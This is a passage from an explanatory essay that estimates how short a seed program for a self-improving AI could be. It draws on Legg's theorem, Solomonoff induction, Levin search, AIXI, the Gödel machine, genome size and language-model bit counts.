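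A practical seed has to be much faster, and Legg points out that a similar limit applies to fast predictors. Reversing a predictor's guesses produces a sequence that defeats it, and this takes almost no extra time, so the sequence is fast to compute if the predictor is fast. Every practical predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is both simple and quick to compute. How much this matters depends on whether the predictor encounters such a sequence. It matters a great deal for the majority rule, which fails on alternating patterns, because these are common. The sequence that defeats a sophisticated predictor comes from a program that contains a copy of the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. Weather and chemistry are unlikely to produce such a sequence, but a rival might if it had the predictor's code and slightly more computing power. Even then, the predictor could limit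 its losses by acting at random.

Legg proved that no agent can predict *every* system up to a complexity well above its own, as a commenter on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* correctly states. An agent can still predict some systems more complex than itself, and even a program that always answers 0 does so. Mahoney overstated Legg's result when he asked about the simplest self-improving system. He said Legg had proved that an agent can't predict a system more complex than itself, and inferred that self-improvement must work by experiment, like evolution.

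A program deciding whether to build a more complex successor can't foresee everything that every possible successor might do, but it may be able to predict what a particular successor will do in the respects that matter. For instance, if a new sorting routine comes with a proof that it sorts correctly, the program can check the proof even if the routine is longer than the program. Legg's theorem therefore doesn't show that self-improvement must involve a lot of trial and error, although it may.

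### Solomonoff induction

A universal predictor does exist if it doesn't have to be a program that finishes its calculations. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. Solomonoff induction considers every hypothesis that a program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to the symbols x, the combined probability is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

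where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to describe starts with about a million times the weight of one that takes 30 bits. Each new symbol then reduces the share of the hypotheses that thought it unlikely.

The method learns quickly. Suppose the true source of the data is μ. Since μ is one of the hypotheses in the sum,

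ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

One standard way to score a predictor is to add log₂(1/q) bits to its loss whenever it gave probability q to the symbol that came next. The inequality implies that the total loss of Solomonoff's method is at most K(μ) bits more than that of a predictor that knew the source from the beginning. If the source takes 100 bits to describe, the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence continues.

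Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, give a similar guarantee for any learner that averages over a list of hypotheses containing the truth. Its total error is at most about the number of bits needed to tell it the truth. For a truth that takes 100 bits to describe, their limit on the total expected error is about 69 in the units they use. If the learner instead follows only its single most probable hypothesis, the limit rises to about 3 × 10³¹, though they say the actual error is often much smaller. Listing every computable hypothesis would ensure that the list includes any computable truth, but the learner would then no longer be computable. In the second half of the paper, they restate Legg's negative results and conclude that there is no hope of a practical algorithm that can learn all computable data.

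Solomonoff's definition is only a few lines long, but this is consistent with Legg's lower bound, which applies to programs that always return an answer. Solomonoff's formula requires knowing how every program will behave forever, and h is the part of this knowledge that concerns programs of up to n bits.

A computer can at best produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on Solomonoff's probabilities, with no way to tell when they are close. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, examines whether this counts as a universal method of prediction. Anyone who uses it has to decide when to stop and accept the current estimate. If a computable rule makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it. Otherwise, a computer can't carry out the method. Allowing predictors to use stronger, uncomputable resources doesn't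 solve the problem, because the same argument works at each higher level.

This affects the reply to Troynikov in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, which uses Solomonoff's method together with "an approximation scheme" as its example of an ideal reasoner with a short description. It is still true that a better predictor can be simpler. But with the approximation, the reasoner is a short computable program, so by Legg's theorem there are simple sequences it will never learn to predict.

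*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) avoids the diagonal argument by giving programs access to an oracle that answers questions about other programs with the same access. If a program uses the oracle to find out what a predictor will guess and then does the opposite, any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, so the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases like this. With the oracle, a predictor can be as good as any in its class, to within a constant, and still belong to that class. However, the oracle isn't computable, so this doesn't produce a program that could serve as a seed.

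Kusum also considers data that are only partly regular, which are closer to what a real mind encounters. In one example, every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved that Solomonoff's original method can fail to learn even this pattern, although a version with probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 succeeds. Kusum's predictor learns such patterns too. Legg's theorem doesn't directly cover these cases, because no predictor could make only finitely many errors on the whole sequence.

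Some AI researchers treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical systems should approach. Sterkenburg argues that this advice has little content. Its weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and for any computable predictor, some choice of machine makes it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's method. Any approximation also loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. In Sterkenburg's view, every learner that can run has an inductive bias: it favours some patterns over others and will fail where its assumptions are wrong. The practical question is which bias suits the data the learner will meet. How long a seed program must be therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify a bias that works well enough in our world at a feasible speed, and Legg's theorem doesn't give that number.

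## How short could the starting program be if computing power were unlimited?

With no limit on computing time, the starting program could probably be very short, because it could use blind search instead of knowledge. It would try other programs one after another, with no guide to which are promising. For this it would need only a way to run any program, which takes very little code, and a way to recognise success.

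### The smallest universal machines

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a computer, reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. At every step it is in one of a fixed number of states. Its rules specify what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol it reads. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine on its tape.

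In 1956 Claude Shannon asked how small a universal Turing machine could be. Woods and Neary (2009), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, recount that Marvin Minsky and Watanabe then competed to find the smallest one, and that by 1962 Minsky had found one with 7 states and 4 symbols. It imitates a tag system, which repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a string and adds others at the end based on the first symbol deleted.

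*On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, 2026) lists the current records. The last column below roughly counts the bits needed to write out each machine's rules, if every entry is either "halt" or a choice of symbol, direction and next state.

| States | Symbols | Entries in the rule table | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 36 | 223 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 156 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 135 |
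| 5 | 5 | 25 | 142 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 135 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 156 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 | 178 |

Some smaller machines are universal in a weaker sense. One has 2 states and 4 symbols, so its rules fit in 32 bits. But it works only if an endlessly repeated pattern already fills the tape on both sides of the input, so part of the complexity is in the tape rather than the rules.

Woods and Neary showed that the smallest machines are not exponentially slow, although they had seemed to be for decades. Short code therefore doesn't have to be exponentially slow. Their small machines can imitate a computation of t steps in roughly t⁶ steps, which is slow but far from exponential. The enormous running times later in this section come from searching through programs and have little to do with the small size of the machine that runs them.

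A universal machine can also be written as a program. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives one that is 232 bits (29 bytes) long and can run any program written in the same notation, in which everything is a function. A program that generates the prime numbers takes 167 bits in this language. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight commands, takes 829 bits. This gives a value for the constant c for translating between two languages, and it fits Kolmogorov's expectation of hundreds of bits.

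None of these machines is intelligent by itself, though a universal machine could run an intelligent program if one were on its tape. With a blank tape, the 4-state machine does nothing useful. To play chess, it needs a chess program on the tape, which may be thousands of times longer than the machine's rules. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that an interpreter has a fixed complexity but can run programs of any complexity, because the additional complexity is in its data.

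### A program that searches for a mind

However, a universal machine can try every program. Suppose some program could pass a very hard test. A second program, the searcher, lists all programs in order of length, gives each one the test, and prints the first that passes. It runs each candidate for a few steps at a time, so a program that never stops can't block the others. Since the searcher prints the passing program, that program can't be much more complex than the searcher, even if it is a billion bits long.

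The searcher is also a possible seed, because running it for long enough would produce the winner. It consists of an interpreter, a loop that lists programs, and the examination. The interpreter and the loop need perhaps a few hundred bits. The examination would make up most of the searcher's length, but a collection of hard problems, each with a short program to check answers, should fit in well under a megabyte.

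The weak point of this argument is the examination. If it is a fixed list of questions whose correct answers total 10,000 bits, a table of those answers, also about 10,000 bits long, will pass. The search tries short programs first, so it would find that table before any longer program that could work out the answers.

An even simpler program that could seem intelligent without being so is one that tries every possible answer to a question until one satisfies the checker. With unlimited time, it passes any test with checkable answers, and it may be only a few hundred bits long. A brute-force search for an intelligent program would then have found just another program that searches by brute force.

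Limiting the candidate's running time rules out this impostor, and stating the limit takes only a few bits. The table can be ruled out by using a formula that generates more questions than any table of reasonable size could hold. Even then, the search could select a narrow specialist. If all the questions are about factoring large numbers, it will find a fast factoring program that can do nothing else. The test therefore has to cover everything the mind should be able to do, and each new subject adds to the searcher's length.

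Yampolskiy also points out that Rice's theorem rules out a test that decides, for every program, whether it is very intelligent. The searcher doesn't need such a test, because it can reject thousands of intelligent programs by mistake as long as it eventually accepts one. But no finite test can guarantee that the program it accepts will do well on questions it hasn't faced, and Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how to test intelligence far above the human level.

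The answers also have to be checkable. This is easy in mathematics, where a short program can verify a long proof. In a comment on Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, a mathematician writes that only experts can read some papers, but that anyone can in principle understand any mathematical result by following its proof one step at a time. The commenter takes this as strong evidence that a rather short program could be the core of a superintelligence. It is better evidence that the checker can be short, because following a proof is much easier than finding one.

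Testing candidates on questions about the physical world requires physical data. The searcher could have each candidate predict the next ten seconds of video from a camera and compare the prediction with what happened, but the system would no longer be closed. If the winner must also have goals that people would endorse, the test has to specify those goals, which could take much more code than a test of ability. Even if the test included everything in human brains, it would still need a rule for deriving goals from that data.

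Another way to get a mind from a short program is to simulate a whole universe, as in Yudkowsky's example of a civilization in a few hundred bits. Such a program doesn't pick out a particular mind, so a description of one must also include its location. Any of the mind's complexity that isn't in the laws of the universe must be in the location, but the location could still be fairly short. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the observable universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history, so a number that picks out one of them takes about 400 bits. If the laws take a few hundred more, as Yudkowsky guesses, the total is under 1,000 bits, plus code to turn a region of simulated matter into a usable program. This assumes that the laws alone determine everything that happens. If chance plays a part, the description must also record the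 outcomes of the relevant chance events, which could take vastly more bits.

### Levin search and its cost

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to divide search time among programs that gives each program of length l a share proportional to 2^(−l). A 10-bit program gets half as much time as a 9-bit one. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the shares add up to no more than the total time. This is better than giving every program equal time, which wastes most of the search.

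The version in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) runs in rounds. It starts with a small budget of T steps, runs each program of length l (up to log₂ T) for T × 2^(−l) steps, and checks any answer. If nothing passes, it doubles T and starts again. With a budget of 1,024 steps, for instance, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. A program of L bits that needs t steps, including the time to check its answer, gets enough time once the budget reaches 2^L × t. Earlier rounds were smaller, so they add little, and the whole search costs about

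2^L × t steps.

Other ways of dividing the time can slow programs far more. Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a scheme in which the first program on the list runs on every second step, the second on every second step that remains, and so on. This slows program number k by a factor of about 2^k. A 10-bit program might be around number 1,000 on the list, so its slowdown would be about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of 2¹⁰.

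Computer scientists call Levin search optimal because its slowdown, a factor of 2^L, doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If a certain program is the fastest way to factor numbers, Levin search is slower than that program by the same multiple whether the numbers have 100 digits or 1,000. Its running time therefore grows at the same rate as the fastest program's, but the multiple is so large that the search is impractical unless that program is very short.

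The size of a large AI training run shows how impractical blind search is. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that relays figures from the *New York Times*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations, or about 2⁹⁰. A blind search using that many calculations could cover programs of up to about 90 bits, but only if each one finished in a single step. The table shows how far the search could get if programs took longer.

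| Total operations | 1 step per program | A million steps per program | 10¹⁵ steps per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ (a very large training run) | 90 bits | 70 bits | 40 bits |
| 10¹²⁰ (Lloyd's limit for the universe) | 399 bits | 379 bits | 349 bits |

Lloyd gets the larger number from physics. Quantum mechanics limits how many operations per second a system can perform with a given amount of energy, and Lloyd applies this limit to all the energy within reach since the Big Bang. A search that used the entire observable universe as a computer for its whole history would not get past programs of about 400 bits, or 50 bytes.

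Faster computers barely change this. The computation used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI. Each year of that growth would let a blind search reach programs 2.3 bits longer. Even with as much computation as GPT-6 Astra used, a blind search could not be expected to find a program for the primes unless one exists that is much shorter than Tromp's, which is 167 bits long.

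These figures limit how large a seed Yampolskiy's brute-force search could find. Each candidate has to run long enough to show some ability. If that takes 10¹⁵ steps, the seed has to fit in about 40 bits, or five letters of ordinary text. Even a seed of a few hundred bits, which would be extremely short, is too long for any physically possible blind search to find reliably.

### Why a guide makes such a difference

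The number of programs a search must try depends on the share that pass the examination, and program length determines that number only when very few pass. If one in a billion passes, a random search will need about a billion attempts, whether the programs are 100 bits long or a million. A single passing program of L bits guarantees that at least one in 2^L longer programs passes, because adding unused bits to the end doesn't change what it does. The true share might be much greater if many different designs work. Nobody has a good estimate of it for intelligent programs.

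A search can also spend more of its time on promising programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives a more general form of Levin's rule, in which a search of T total steps runs each program q for at most P(q) × T steps, where P(q) is the probability the search assigns to q in advance. Blind search sets P(q) to 2^(−l) for a program l bits long. If a guide assigns the right program a probability of one in a million, the search takes about a million times as long as that program needs, even if the program is a megabyte long.

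A better programming language can have the same effect. If one short instruction means "train a neural network", a 60-bit program can do things that would take thousands of bits on a Turing machine. As with the choice of machine, an accurate measure of the seed's size has to include the language or the guide.

In 2015 two academics based in Sweden disagreed over whether there is a good enough way to guide a search for a superintelligence. Husfeldt (2015), in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek*, imagined a library that contains every computer program up to an enormous length. A superintelligence is somewhere in the library, but exhaustive search would never find it. Husfeldt accepted that evolution had followed some path through the library to the human brain, but he thought that people did not know how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently. He also pointed out that for many computational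 problems, nobody has found anything better than exhaustive search despite decades of work.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the library must have a lot of structure, because otherwise people couldn't write useful programs. He agreed that many problems probably have no fast general solution, but saw no reason a superintelligent program would need one. People could imitate evolution's small steps and also use their own intelligence to make large ones.

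Häggström had the stronger argument. The most capable AI systems of 2026 come from machine learning, which Husfeldt considered an unlikely route. In training, a computer repeatedly calculates which small changes to the numbers in a neural network would reduce the network's errors, and makes them. With 10²⁷ operations, this method can set many billions of numbers to useful values, while blind search could try every setting of only 90 on-off switches. This isn't evidence for a tiny seed, though, because training finds the errors by comparing the network's output with large amounts of data.

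### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI, the best-known definition of an ideal agent that needs no such guide, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be generating its surroundings and discards those that conflict with what it has observed. Of the rest, it gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff induction does. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose its later actions optimally.

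AIXI's definition fits in a few lines, but it can't serve as a seed program because no computer can carry it out, for the same reason that none can carry out Solomonoff induction. AIXI also doesn't improve itself. Its rule for choosing actions never changes, and it is already ideal by its own standard.

A computable version, AIXI(t,l), considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005) describes how it works. Before acting, AIXI(t,l) checks every proof up to a certain length to find programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. At each step, it runs all these programs and follows the one that predicts the most reward. If the longest proof has L bits, the preparation takes about L × 2^L steps, and each action can then take t × 2^l steps. With l at 400 bits,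 a single action could use more operations than Lloyd's limit for the whole universe.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's objection to AIXI(t,l) was that its search procedure is fixed, so it can never escape these costs. The Gödel machine, his alternative, may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It would therefore meet even Yampolskiy's strictest definition of recursive self-improvement. It works as follows:

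1. The initial code contains an ordinary problem solver, which starts acting in the world straight away. This can be a simple learning method that is far from the best.
2. The code also contains a list of axioms. They describe how the hardware behaves, what each operation costs, what is known about the environment, what counts as reward, and what the initial code itself is. Including the last item isn't circular, since programs can print their own code.
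3. Alongside the problem solver, a proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. It chooses them by a form of Levin search. Each of these programs can propose a rewrite, called a switchprog, and extend a proof using only the axioms and valid rules of inference, so a false step can't enter the proof.
4. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular kind of statement, namely that running the switchprog now leads to higher expected reward than continuing with the present code.
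5. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the switchprog. The new code may have a different problem solver, a different proof searcher, or both, and the process continues from there.

Schmidhuber proves that any such rewrite is "globally optimal". This follows from the comparison in step 4, because keeping the present code includes continuing to search. The expected reward for keeping it already accounts for every better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof that switching now is better also proves that switching is better than waiting. The machine therefore can't get stuck with a small improvement that provably rules out a larger one.

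This optimality is relative to the axioms and the initial search method. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a rewrite within the lifetime of the universe, or ever. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful rewrites may be impossible to prove useful, and the machine has to ignore those. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with such rewrites either. But programmers constantly adopt changes because the changes did well in tests, without proof that they are useful.

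The proof search is also slowed by blind search. Finding a proof-writing program of L bits takes about 2^L times as long as running it, so 10²⁷ operations are enough to search programs of up to about 70 bits if each runs for a million steps. So short a program is unlikely to produce a proof that a change to a real piece of software raises its expected reward for the rest of its life, on real hardware and in a partly unknown world. Schmidhuber estimates that the fixed slowdowns in Hutter's methods are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and argues that a Gödel machine could remove such slowdowns by rewriting its searcher. It could, but only after the original, slow searcher had found a proof justifying the rewrite.

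Replacing the searcher raises a logical problem too. Yampolskiy cites Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine therefore can't show in general that the proofs of a successor with the same axioms will be trustworthy. He also mentions the "procrastination paradox", in which a machine can always justify making a change later and so never makes it. Some recent language-model agents are inspired by the Gödel machine but don't require proof, and keep a change if it does well in tests.

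## How much must a capable mind know beyond its starting program?

A machine without the computing power for blind search needs knowledge to guide it, which it must either learn or get from its programmers. Turing (1950) compared these two routes when he asked how to build a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He would have been surprised if it needed more than about 10⁹ bits of storage, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they discarded nothing (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion).

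Turing proposed the child machine as a faster way to build an adult mind than programming all of it. He divided an adult mind into its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and only the first of these would need a programmer. He didn't expect to get it right at once, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This resembles evolution, except that an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause. Turing left open whether the machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference.

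Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that educating a child program would take less than 1 per cent of the labour of writing the adult program directly. But he thought Turing had underestimated how much mechanism the child program needs. By then researchers had spent half a century mostly programming adult skills, and Hall thought they were close to building a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow. He wrote that how much program this ability takes "remains to be seen", though we have since learned part of the answer from language models.

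### How the bits divide

The code that trains a language model can be very short. In *microgpt*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy fits everything needed to train and run a small one into one Python file of about 8,400 characters, or 67,000 bits. The program reads a list of first names, learns to predict each next letter, and then invents new names. Its design closely follows GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Karpathy calls the file the complete algorithm and says everything else is "just efficiency".

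That is a slight exaggeration, because companies also train their models on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, which takes more code and more data. But much of the extra code in a large laboratory only spreads the work over thousands of processors.

Most of a language model's bits are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The French company Mistral released the trillion weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026. They take up a terabyte if each is stored in 8 bits, a common format. The text that such models learn from is larger still. The script's list has 32,000 names, according to the guide *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, but commercial models learn from trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ten trillion tokens is a plausible round figure, and 17 bits are enough to pick each one from a vocabulary of about 130,000.

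The nearest thing people have to a starting program is the genome. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues) reports 3.055 billion base pairs, each of which takes 2 bits to record because it has four possible values. A person has two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) estimates how many bits it would take to list every connection between neurons in a human brain.

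| Item | Arithmetic | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp's universal machine | length as written | 232 | 29 bytes |
| Code that trains a small language model | 8,400 characters × 8 | 6.7 × 10⁴ | 8.4 kilobytes |
| Knowledge in a language model, by Mahoney's estimate | given directly | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| Human genome | 3.055 × 10⁹ × 2 | 6.1 × 10⁹ | 0.76 gigabytes |
| Weights of Mistral Large 4 | 10¹² × 8 | 8 × 10¹² | 1 terabyte |
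| Text for training a large model | 10¹³ × 17 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 21 terabytes |
| List of connections in a human brain | 10¹⁴ × 128 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1,600 terabytes |

Even if the full training code for Large 4 were a thousand times longer than Karpathy's file, it would be less than 0.001% as long as the weights. So for language models, Turing was right that a little mechanism and many blank sheets can be enough. However, the table gives storage sizes, which can be much larger than Kolmogorov complexity.

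### Why the weights are less complex than they look

Anyone who has the training code, the data and the random seed can run the training again and get the same weights. (The random seed is the number from which a program derives all its "random" choices, and has nothing to do with a seed program.) Therefore

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random seed) + c.

Karpathy's script is small enough to check this by hand. Its 4,192 parameters take up about 268,000 bits, since Python stores each one in 64 bits. The random seed is fixed at 42. Training uses one name per step for 1,000 steps, so only 1,000 of the names matter. At about seven characters a name, counting the end marker, and just under 5 bits a character, the names come to about 33,000 bits. The code adds 67,000 bits, for a total of about 100,000. The weights look like noise, but a machine that runs Python can reproduce them from the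 code and names, which together are less than half as long as the weights.

The inequality is much less useful for a large model. The text in the table is about twenty times as long as the weights of Large 4, and it would probably still be longer after good compression. If so, the weights file is a shorter description of the weights than the recipe is. Rerunning the training exactly is also harder, because the rounding changes when thousands of processors add numbers in a slightly different order. A complete recipe has to specify that order too.

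A short training program can still need a lot of computation and data. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training Large 4 took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. That is nearly six million processor-hours, none of which counts towards Kolmogorov complexity. People wrote the training text over centuries, and much of it reports things that somebody had to observe. Karpathy's 67,000 bits of code would learn nothing about names without its list of names.

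### The genome as an upper bound

Every human researcher grew from a genome of 0.76 gigabytes, so that much code seems to be enough for a learner that can reach human level. The genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections, because that list is about two million times longer.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare people with the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and a complete table of their possible connections would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold 200 million bits, more than enough to specify each connection separately. The human genome is only about thirty times as long, but it has to produce a cortex of some ten billion neurons, which it does with rules about which kinds of cell connect to which.

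To test how much ability such rules can carry, the researchers gave a network with about 600,000 connections, which learns to recognise handwritten digits, a "genome" in the form of a second network of only about 2,000 numbers. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on digits and fitting the small one to the result. The small network could then generate a large one that classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent for ordinary training and 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was still 79 per cent with a genome half that size or less, at 1,038-fold compression. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so the ability depended on their arrangement.

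*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) finds similar compression in networks with internal memory, and suggests that a network's size may be partly independent of how difficult its task is. In the digit experiment, however, the knowledge came from training on many examples, and the researchers compressed it afterwards. The human genome also contains the results of a very long search, and a programmer who wanted a seed of the same length would have to find out what to put in it.

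A more basic objection is that DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one reader points out that aliens who received a human genome and no instructions could not build a human. As with any program, the choice of machine matters. But another commenter replies that the genome is "self-hosting", since it contains the designs for the cell machinery that reads it. A third would be surprised if translating between DNA and the programming language C added more than 1 to 10 megabytes. This is only a guess, and the same commenter notes that the real obstacle would be the computing power needed to simulate the chemistry. Cells don't have to simulate it, but a fast equivalent for an ordinary computer might need longer code, so the genome is better evidence about Kolmogorov complexity than about the length of a practical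 seed.

Other readers suggest that development adds complexity, as when a video game generates a whole landscape from one number. The reply in the same discussion is that this process produces detail but not useful design. Finding a starting number that produces a particular arrangement would take about 2¹⁰⁰ tries if the arrangement takes 100 bits to specify. Learning, however, can leave a brain with far more useful information than its genome contained.

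The genome is also longer than a mind requires, because it has to build a liver and an immune system too, and much of it may do nothing. People and chimpanzees differ at only about 1.2 per cent of the genome positions that can be matched, which comes to some 73 million bits, or 9 megabytes. These differences are changes to a working ape genome and would be useless without the rest of it, so 9 megabytes is not a measure of what human intelligence requires. Nobody has isolated the part of the genome that produces a general learner. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to an online textbook on neural networks, argues that the brain's apparent complexity is no reason to rule out a simple explanation, and gives the example of natural selection, a simple principle behind the diversity of life. This leaves room for a much shorter seed but is not evidence that one exists.

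### What upbringing and culture add

A newborn has a complete genome but can't do research. At 150 words a minute for five hours a day, a person would take in about 330 million words, or two billion characters, over twenty years. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per character, so this amounts to about 2 × 10⁹ bits. Adding the genome brings the total to about a gigabyte. This excludes everything a person learns by looking, touching and practising. Turing thought that some of these channels were dispensable. He cited the education of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood, as evidence that two-way communication between teacher and pupil is enough.

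By the same rough count, ten trillion tokens of training data is more than 20,000 times as much text as a person hears or reads in those twenty years. People might need less text because they start with better assumptions about the world, get more from their senses and from trying things out, or learn more from each sentence. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes. A seed that learned as well as a child would therefore need far less text than today's models, but it might need more built-in structure than Karpathy's file has.

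The genome puts a bound on the size of a learner, which is different from a fast self-improver. People with much the same genome as ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone invented writing, and the first electronic computers came about five thousand years after that. A child raised without language or teachers would have no chance of designing a better mind. Even well-educated adults improve their methods slowly, with the help of books and colleagues, and none of them has yet rewritten a brain. A program no longer than the genome might therefore be enough to start a long process that ends in self-improvement, but only with a culture to learn from and perhaps decades of schooling. (How far human success depends on the learner's design and how far on accumulated content is also at issue in the dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.)

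### Learning without a library

Some learners don't need a culture because they can generate all the experience they need. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017. The programmers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates how promising each legal move is and who will probably win. The program uses these estimates to search ahead, and the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. It then trains the network to match the search's choices and the game's final result, and plays the next games with the improved network.

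AlphaZero began with random moves. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In the full nine-hour run it played 44 million games against itself. Because the training code generated these games, the inequality for weights has no data term here. AlphaZero's skill at chess therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity no greater than that of the rules, the training code and the random seed, plus a constant.

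This worked because the rules of chess are a perfect and very fast simulation of the game, and they also determine who has won. No equally good simulation of the human body exists, so designing a drug still requires data from patients. A system can build a simulator from what it already knows, but practising in it will also teach the system the simulator's mistakes, so someone eventually has to run a clinical trial, which might take years. Mathematics and parts of programming are closer to chess, because a computer can check the results.

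Even in the open world, how much a mind can learn depends heavily on how information reaches it. Turing noticed that if a teacher can only reward or punish, the pupil can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. A machine that gets only a pass or a fail for each attempt has the same limit, so it would need at least a billion attempts to receive Mahoney's 10⁹ bits. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could use language. Training on text provides such a channel, which is a large part of why language models could acquire broad knowledge before attempting any task.

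### How small can a capable model be?

If much of a model's size is wasted, a mind could need far less than a terabyte of learned content. In 2025 Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured how much ability open language models get from each parameter. For each model, they estimated how many parameters a standard reference model would need to match its test scores, then divided this by the model's real size to get its "capability density". The highest density doubled about every three and a half months, so a new model could match one from a year earlier that was about eleven times its size.

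The trend can't continue for long. Another ten years of it would fit the ability of a trillion-parameter model into about fifty parameters. There must be a minimum size, but the trend doesn't show what it is. Test scores can also overstate the ability of small models, particularly when developers train them on the answers of larger models or on questions similar to those in the test.

The minimum is easier to estimate for plain facts. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to exploit, and found that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found about 2 bits per parameter for facts about invented people. At these rates, Mahoney's 10⁹ bits would fill between 280 million and 500 million parameters. More efficient training could raise the rates a little, but a limit would remain because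 a list of unrelated facts doesn't compress.

A model could store fewer facts and look up the rest. In June 2025 Karpathy proposed a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters built for ability rather than encyclopedic knowledge. It would not store the date of William the Conqueror's death, but would recognise the name and look up the date when needed. In an interview that October, he suggested that even a billion parameters might eventually be enough.

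Reasoning alone can fit in much less space, at least in a narrow field. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a network with only 7 million parameters that solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring rules from a few coloured grids. Many language models thousands of times its size scored lower. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it solved 8 per cent. But it had trained on puzzles of the same type and could not read a sentence. A general core would have to know enough about the world to notice what it doesn't know, choose what to look up, and understand what it finds. Nobody has shown how much of a language model's knowledge this takes.

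Judging by Large 4, the two are hard to separate. According to Franzen, only 49 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time. But which ones are active depends on the text, so the model still has to store all trillion.

None of these results sets a minimum for how much a generally capable mind must know, and Legg's theorem about predictors doesn't supply one for a mind that has to deal with only one world. The small models do show that some capable systems need far less stored content than the largest ones have. But looking facts up doesn't remove the need for them, and a core that depends on a library can't work in a closed system unless the seed includes the library. At 8 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter core would take up one gigabyte, not much more than the human genome, which a child has before learning any words. Such a core wouldn't be a small starting point, however,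 because developers would probably get it by training on trillions of tokens or by compressing a larger model.

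## Is there a level of ability below which self-improvement fades out?

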